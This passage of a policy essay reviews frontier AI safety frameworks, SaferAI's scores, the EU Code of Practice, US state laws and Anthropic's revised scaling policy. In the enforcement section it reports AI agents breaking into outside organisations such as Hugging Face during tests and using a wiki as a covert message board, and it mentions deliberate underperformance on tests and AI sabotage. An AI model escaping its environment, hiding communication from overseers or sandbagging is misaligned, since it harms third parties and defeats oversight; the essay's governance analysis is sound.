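Bloomfield and Rushby share Greenblatt's concern, and call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance. Under the method they designed to counter these, the author must list every reason the safety argument might fail, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The author can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to disprove it. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much it should change a reader's mind, so they give no weight to a test that a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one.

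This is a good answer in principle, but the method still depends on authors who want to find the flaws in their own work. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was bad even though it came from an industry with decades of experience. Engineers also rely on an independent reviewer to find what the author missed, but AI companies' frameworks rarely provide for one.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

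The engineers' criticism rests on examples, which may not be typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored every framework that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. The co-authors work at SaferAI, and one of them, Simeon Campos, wrote the 2023 critique of these policies.

The researchers took 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that Campos and others had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (safeguards, for example) and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework scored zero on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may" earned a lower score than a commitment such as "we will". One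 researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. They published their reasons for all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
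| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

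Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard and said that low scores might be natural in such a young field. The scores for individual areas are more informative than the totals, because several of the weakest areas are essential to a safety case.

A safety case needs an objective, but no company stated what combination of severity and probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, gave rough numbers for the severe harm it wanted to prevent, but not for the probability of that harm it would accept. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's strongest point.

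A safety case also needs a reason to believe that the promised safeguards are enough. Buhl and colleagues identified this as the main thing a framework lacks. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, with 50 percent, and half the companies scored 10 percent or less. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

The companies scored even lower on commitments to look for kinds of risk they didn't already know about. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored 10 percent at most. OpenAI had promised a dedicated effort of this kind in 2023 and later dropped it. Measures against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6 percent.

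On governance, only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for these risks. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. Google DeepMind's changes included vaguer thresholds and optional safety case updates in version 3.0. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

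The xAI draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version. In July, between the draft and the final version, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason. They object that neither company published a log of its changes with reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether a change corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. A company may well discover that it put a threshold in the wrong place, but if it has a good reason to move it, it can publish that reason with little effort.

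### Which gaps the newness of AI can explain

The last row of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the highest-scoring provisions would get 54 percent overall, three times the median. It would get 75 percent in governance, where the median is 20, but only 39 percent in risk analysis, where the median is 17.

Stelling and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so an AI company without them has chosen not to copy a known practice. Weak analysis may instead reflect an unsolved problem, because nobody has a proven way to calculate the chance that a language model will help cause a catastrophe. If they are right, the newness of the field excuses a company for not calculating that chance, but not for operating without an auditor.

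*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction. It reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree or don't know enough. Others arise where AI practice conflicts with established risk management. For the rest, people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly. Companies can cite the novelty of AI as an excuse for the first kind and sometimes for the second, but hardly for the third. The list leaves out governance, where the SaferAI scores suggest that the third kind is common.

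In some respects, the AI companies' frameworks go further than established standards. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, the general standard that Campos had used in 2023. They found that companies often didn't define risk, justify their thresholds or explain how a test result related to the severity and likelihood of harm. But some frameworks had channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly cover, and some provided for outsiders to stress-test safeguards, which standards rarely mention. The standards are also abstract and weren't written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews a standard only every five years, and the models it was written for may be long out of use by then.

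Ziosi and colleagues' finding about revisions is relevant to the claim that frameworks are first drafts. Most frameworks have a section on future revisions, as the standards require. The standards also expect an organisation to keep making its risk management more suitable, adequate and effective, and the researchers want companies to explain how they ensure this. If revisions don't have to be improvements, a company can keep its promise to revise the document by making it weaker.

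Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, concluded in February 2026 that the effectiveness of these frameworks was uncertain. They called the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but noted that they do not fully match international standards and usually set no numerical limits on risk. Outsiders had done little to check whether companies complied, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standardised external audits existed. There was also no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk was acceptable.

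These verdicts agree, but they aren't fully independent. SaferAI staff helped write both Ziosi papers, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of the international report. The engineers are a different group, so agreement between their criticisms and the scores, such as on the missing limits for acceptable risk, is stronger evidence.

### What a score leaves out

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A careful company that publishes little will score low, and a careless one may score high if its framework is well written.

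The outside assessors also scored whether a framework described a process, but couldn't tell whether the process was good. A company gets credit for a clear capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it. It also gets credit for hiring auditors even if they aren't competent.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice to read frameworks alone. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies publish and do, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Companies that don't build the most capable models can also make ambitious promises more easily, because they may never have to keep them. The combined score of 54 percent includes some of those promises, so it reflects commitments that companies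 have been willing to write down but could not necessarily carry out.

The researchers had good reasons for leaving out system cards and other reports on individual models. These reports vary widely in length and detail, and may describe something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a lasting commitment. But a safety case is an argument about an individual system, so a company that had published an excellent one for its latest model would have earned no points for it in this study unless its framework required it.

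## July 2025 onward: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws turn frameworks into duties

The frameworks that SaferAI scored were promises that a company could rewrite whenever it liked. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have also had legal duties in the European Union. Most of the leading developers have signed a code that requires them to justify the release of each such model to a regulator in writing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require safety frameworks. METR hoped in 2023 that regulators would draw on practices companies had already tried, so these laws are a good test of whether the early policies influenced regulation.

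### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose harm to health, safety or society could spread widely. A model falls in this group by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from attackers.

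The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign can show they comply by following the Code, while others have to show it some other way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

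Of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored, six have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, and G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA aren't on the Commission's list. Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines in return, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

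The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, had no power to enforce them for another year. Its enforcement powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models were already enforceable (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The same package gave the AI Office more power over those models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026).

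Developers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How a signatory decides that a model is safe enough

A signatory starts with a framework much like the ones companies already had. It describes the risk levels the company will watch for, the safeguards each level would require, who is responsible, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. At least once a year, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

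The Code requires a changelog for every revision, explaining what changed and why. SaferAI had criticised Google DeepMind and xAI for publishing no such log when they weakened their frameworks. The Code partly fixes this, because the AI Office will see the reasons, but companies don't have to publish the full log.

For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months earlier, but as a signatory it must now assess manipulation, a closely related risk, for every covered model. Companies must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, which they had barely promised to do in their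 voluntary frameworks.

The company then analyses the risks by working out how each kind of harm might happen, testing the model, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The testers have to be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the people likely to misuse it. They also have to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas OpenAI reportedly allowed only days in 2025.

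A company may give the estimate in words instead of numbers, such as by calling a risk "moderate", or its probability "unlikely" and its impact "high". Companies can therefore be as vague as Anthropic was when Campos criticised it in 2023.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. These tiers are in effect capability thresholds, but the company also has to justify how its use of them keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues had found that this justification was missing from the voluntary frameworks.

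It also has to leave a safety margin for improvements after release, weak tests and safeguards that attackers get round. The Code asks only for a margin "appropriate" to the risk, without settling how large it should be. Anthropic had dropped its sixfold buffer over the same question.

The company may go ahead only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule applies to development and internal use as well as release. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks, the chapter has no general clause allowing a company to weaken its standards because a rival has released something dangerous. It does let a company skip security against theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. A company could still take its rivals into account when defining acceptable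 risk, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

### The Model Report

Before releasing a model, the company sets all this out in a Safety and Security Model Report. Its central part is a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

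The rest is mostly evidence, including the relevant test results, how the testers got the model to perform its best, any comparisons with human performance, and the known limits of the safeguards. For each relevant test, the company adds at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was given and what it did. This is a clever requirement because a score alone may not show that a test was broken. If the samples show that the model failed because a tool crashed, readers will know not to trust the result.

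Independent outsiders normally have to test the model too. They can't depend on the company financially or for their management, and the company has to give them adequate access, time and information. The Code has two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must know of no other reason for concern.
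- The company looks for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception shouldn't cover many frontier models, since a company's best new model usually scores higher on something than its older ones. But the older model used for comparison can be one released before the Code existed, and so never assessed under its rules. The second exception is more worrying, because few organisations can do this work. The company does at least have to tell the AI Office how it met the conditions for an exception. The European Commission has also been consulting experts on how independent and qualified evaluators need to be.

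After release, the company has to revise the Model Report whenever it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined. A serious incident, a near miss, a new tool or a better testing method could be enough. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires a revision, it has to finish the revision before customers get the new version. It also has to update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

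Reports of serious incidents have separate deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident.

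### How close this comes to a safety case

On paper, a good Model Report would contain most of a safety case. It sets a scope by identifying a particular model, describing the versions on offer and their expected uses, and giving the conditions under which the argument fails. The company's criteria for acceptable risk serve as the safety objective, although the company chooses them itself and may state them in words rather than numbers.

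The Code also requires an argument, but it doesn't ask companies to break the argument into claims and connect each one to evidence, as Goemans and colleagues did in their cyber template. A company might therefore try to satisfy it with a few paragraphs and many test results, which would make the weak steps hard to find. But none of the voluntary frameworks legally required a company to explain itself to a regulator, which can ask follow-up questions.

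The Code is strongest on maintenance. A British safety engineer would recognise its idea that a safety argument has an expiry condition and that an incident should reopen the argument. Google DeepMind's framework makes updates to a safety case optional, but the Code requires Google, as a signatory, to update its Model Reports.

Independent review is much weaker. Outside evaluators test the model, and the company attaches any reports they have written, but nobody has to ask them whether the company's overall argument is sound. The natural reviewer is the AI Office, which receives the Model Report by the day of release. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still send its justification for release on time. Either way, the model may be on sale before any official has read why the company considers it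 safe, whereas a nuclear operator in Britain needs a licence before it starts operating.

The AI Office also has limited staff for this. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. They must deal with models from companies that employ thousands of people and release new versions every few weeks.

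So the decision to release does depend on an argument, but the company judges whether the argument succeeds. It does not need permission to release the model, though the AI Office can overrule its judgment afterwards. Under the Act, the Office can demand documents, test the model or have independent experts test it, and order the company to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the EU. Unlike under self-regulation, a company that writes a bad justification risks a fine and the loss of the EU market.

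The full Model Report goes only to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential. Companies publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material. The public and outside researchers therefore can't tell how good any safety cases in these reports are. Wilkinson attributed honest safety cases to the competent regulators who read them, and nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows yet how carefully the AI Office reads the reports.

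### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less argument than the EU does, but much of what it requires is public.

The law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

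With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outsiders played in it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

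SB 53 doesn't require a company to justify its thresholds or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could set a very high threshold in its framework, follow the framework exactly, and release a dangerous model without violating SB 53. But the law does now require large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish and, if they rewrite them, to explain why publicly.

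New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish a safety framework. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies above the revenue threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million.

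Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is also due to take effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Most of the frameworks SaferAI scored didn't provide for internal audit, so even a basic outside check would be an improvement.

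How much the audits improve safety arguments will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures, as in Anthropic's yearly outside review, could confirm that the company ran every promised test without asking whether the tests showed the model was safe. Such an audit would help hold companies to their word, but it wouldn't be an external review of a safety case.

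### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents rather than submitting their existing frameworks to regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and the company said much of it evolved from practices it had followed for years. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that describes what it thinks good practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

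There are sensible reasons for this. Legal documents need precise wording, and a company may want to promise something experimental without risking a fine if it proves impractical. Companies would probably set fewer goals if they had to make all of them legally enforceable.

The separation also lets a company choose which of its promises the law can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. The pause commitment that Anthropic removed two months later was in its voluntary policy. Readers now need to compare the two documents to distinguish what a company has to do from what it currently intends to do.

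This makes it hard to say whether the early policies grew into law, as their supporters had promised, or whether the law set a minimum alongside them. There is a strong case that the Code grew out of them. Its tiers are the companies' capability thresholds, its triggers for extra tests resemble the ones Anthropic and OpenAI invented in 2023, and it calls the main document a "Framework". It would have been much harder to write in 2025 without two years of experience with these policies. In this respect, the original policies achieved one of the goals Karnofsky listed for them.

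But the Code also takes a lot from ordinary risk management. Its sequence of steps is roughly the one Campos accused companies of skipping in 2023. It requires companies to justify their limits, sets deadlines for reporting incidents and protects outside evaluators. These requirements mostly came from risk management or from the drafters, and no company had voluntarily offered all of them. Marta Ziosi, who helped compare the frameworks with international standards, was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting.

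CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations worldwide. That seems the better description of what has happened since July 2025. Google DeepMind removed numbers from its thresholds that September, and Anthropic gave up its pause commitment the following February. Neither change brought the company's framework closer to the Code, which suggests that the voluntary frameworks were not turning into safety cases on their own. The most complete requirement for a safety argument came from a regulator, and companies put much of their response in documents written for regulators. The early frameworks did lead to something better, but mainly because people outside the companies took over the drafting.

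### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), mainly those that weren't already in informal contact with the Office.

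By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for such companies to get their models under control, and said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The duty to report incidents produced mixed results. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and later filed a report on agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, and the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident,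 an attack on the software library RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, but doesn't mention hacking as such. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches without defining "serious". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This gap is a serious problem for anything resembling a safety case, because incidents are the best evidence that an argument for safety was wrong.

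In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Office's requests in general terms. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), she said they covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

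The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exempts the escapes, since they happened during tests. The Commission can respond that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that breaks into another company's servers is clearly operating in those conditions. Article 55 also requires developers to reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release.

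The outcome matters beyond these two cases because the most capable models often spend months inside a company before any customer sees them. Safety engineers want the argument for a system's safety to begin during development. If the exemption covers all those months, the EU can require a company to justify selling a model but can do little about how the company handles the model before then.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers on 6 December. Fines could reach 3 percent of annual sales, and a company can also be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information. California had already sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging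 Face attack.

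## February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause commitment and adopts risk reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. Under version 3.0, it publishes safety goals for itself and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. It also describes what it thinks every leading developer should have to prove.

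Anthropic's main reason was that one careful developer can't keep risk low alone. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had already made an exception for careless rivals in a footnote it added in October 2024, but it applied only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards or was about to. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first.

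### Plans for the company and recommendations for everyone

The old policy required Anthropic to have specific safeguards in place at each capability threshold. For each threshold, the new policy describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a "strong argument" that Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should make.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | The argument it recommends for the industry |
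|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
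| Has enough access and independence to sabotage an AI company or government | Report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, study the model's behaviour, improve attacks on its own safeguards | No user, thief or insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one itself |

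The recommended arguments are closer to a safety case than anything in Anthropic's earlier policies. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it now specifies what a developer should show and which attackers the argument should cover. At the highest threshold, the developer also has to consider that AI systems may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

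But Anthropic doesn't promise to make all of these arguments itself. It expects to meet the recommended standard for basic weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for the other two thresholds, which involve the most dangerous models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations.

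Anthropic also dropped the affirmative case it had promised at AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It replaced its two AI research thresholds with one at roughly the higher level. Williams and Freund note that a risk report may contain some of the same analysis, but that Anthropic no longer has to show it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

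The test for going ahead changed as well. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could release or store a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Now the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it, and the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

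The extra approval is an improvement, because two executives could previously have made that decision alone. But weighing risks against benefits is a much looser standard. Anthropic can count its safety research and influence on policy among the benefits of staying at the frontier, and those are very hard for an outsider to measure.

One reader reminded Karnofsky that the EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, already lets a company proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore still has such a duty in Europe, although it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. In this respect, its legal obligations by February 2026 were stricter than its voluntary policy, which was supposed to describe good practice beyond the law.

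### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if necessary.

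Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race. A single careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, because companies keep much about their security and unreleased models secret. Karnofsky himself expected little good or harm from this part of the policy.

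Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that is easier to trigger. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't keep up, and now starts from a lower one that it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic used to need evidence that a competitor was being careless before it could relax its safeguards, and now needs evidence that competitors are being careful, or are far behind, before it has to strengthen them.

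### Public goals in place of requirements

Anthropic used to rely on the threat of a pause to make its staff build safeguards in time. It now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will publicly grade itself against these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It will try not to make goals easier just because it can't meet them.

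The early record is good. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned long-shot security projects and finished an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Those were fairly easy goals to meet, since a company can launch a project without getting results from it.

In February Anthropic also set itself the harder goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that get past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme combined, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of achieving this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met on 6 October, after a comparison between an automated system and bounties that ran from April to September.

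That is a specific result with a date and a benchmark, and outsiders can hold the company to such a goal more easily than to an undefined "ASL-4". But Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, it would have had to admit this publicly but could still have released its next model.

### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it. He thought the old policy had design flaws that were already damaging the company's safety work, and he didn't accept that the change was a sad necessity.

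Karnofsky's first complaint was that Anthropic couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place in time. People at the company generally understood the old policy to mean that it would have to protect the weights of its most capable future models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security by then without a pause that might last years or a comparable slowdown. The think tank RAND had written that no one could currently achieve the highest level of protection it described.

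Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's ASL-3 defences against jailbreaks would be much weaker without the old policy, because dozens of decisions across many departments had to fit together and everyone knew that the company had publicly promised the result. ASL-3 was hard but achievable, whereas for ASL-4 staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came.

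Karnofsky also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop building and releasing models, at enormous cost. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

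This frank admission supports the engineers who worry about developers judging their own safety arguments. They propose an independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval. Anthropic instead reduced what an unfavorable finding would require of it. In Karnofsky's view, a risk report can just describe the risk, whereas a safety case has to show that the system meets a standard. That probably makes honesty easier, but it also means a developer can report that a model is dangerous without anyone having to act.

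Karnofsky's third reason was that he now expected a long period, which he called the grey zone, in which a company could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. The original plan had assumed that a developer would at some point discover danger, stop, and persuade governments to act. But more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. A company that paused during the grey zone might look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

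A regulator that required safety cases would refuse permission in this situation, because the developer bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky would accept something similar for AI if governments imposed it on everyone, and he compares the recommended arguments to the way American regulators approve drugs. He objects to one company applying that rule to itself while the others ignore it.

He gave two reasons for not waiting until a threshold forced a decision. The old policy was already distorting daily work, he said, and abandoning a promise at the last moment would teach other companies that they could drop their own promises whenever keeping them became inconvenient.

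### The broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument took place, agreed that the old policy was unworkable. He thought that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it, and that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. According to Mowshowitz, who collected much of the debate, hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would.

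Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He asked when the company had decided that the commitments held only in favourable conditions.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that there had been no single moment. He said the early versions were ambiguous about what a commitment meant, and staff had discussed something like version 3 since January 2025. He conceded that the 2023 text and many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in presenting "a much more ironclad view of these commitments". He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment.

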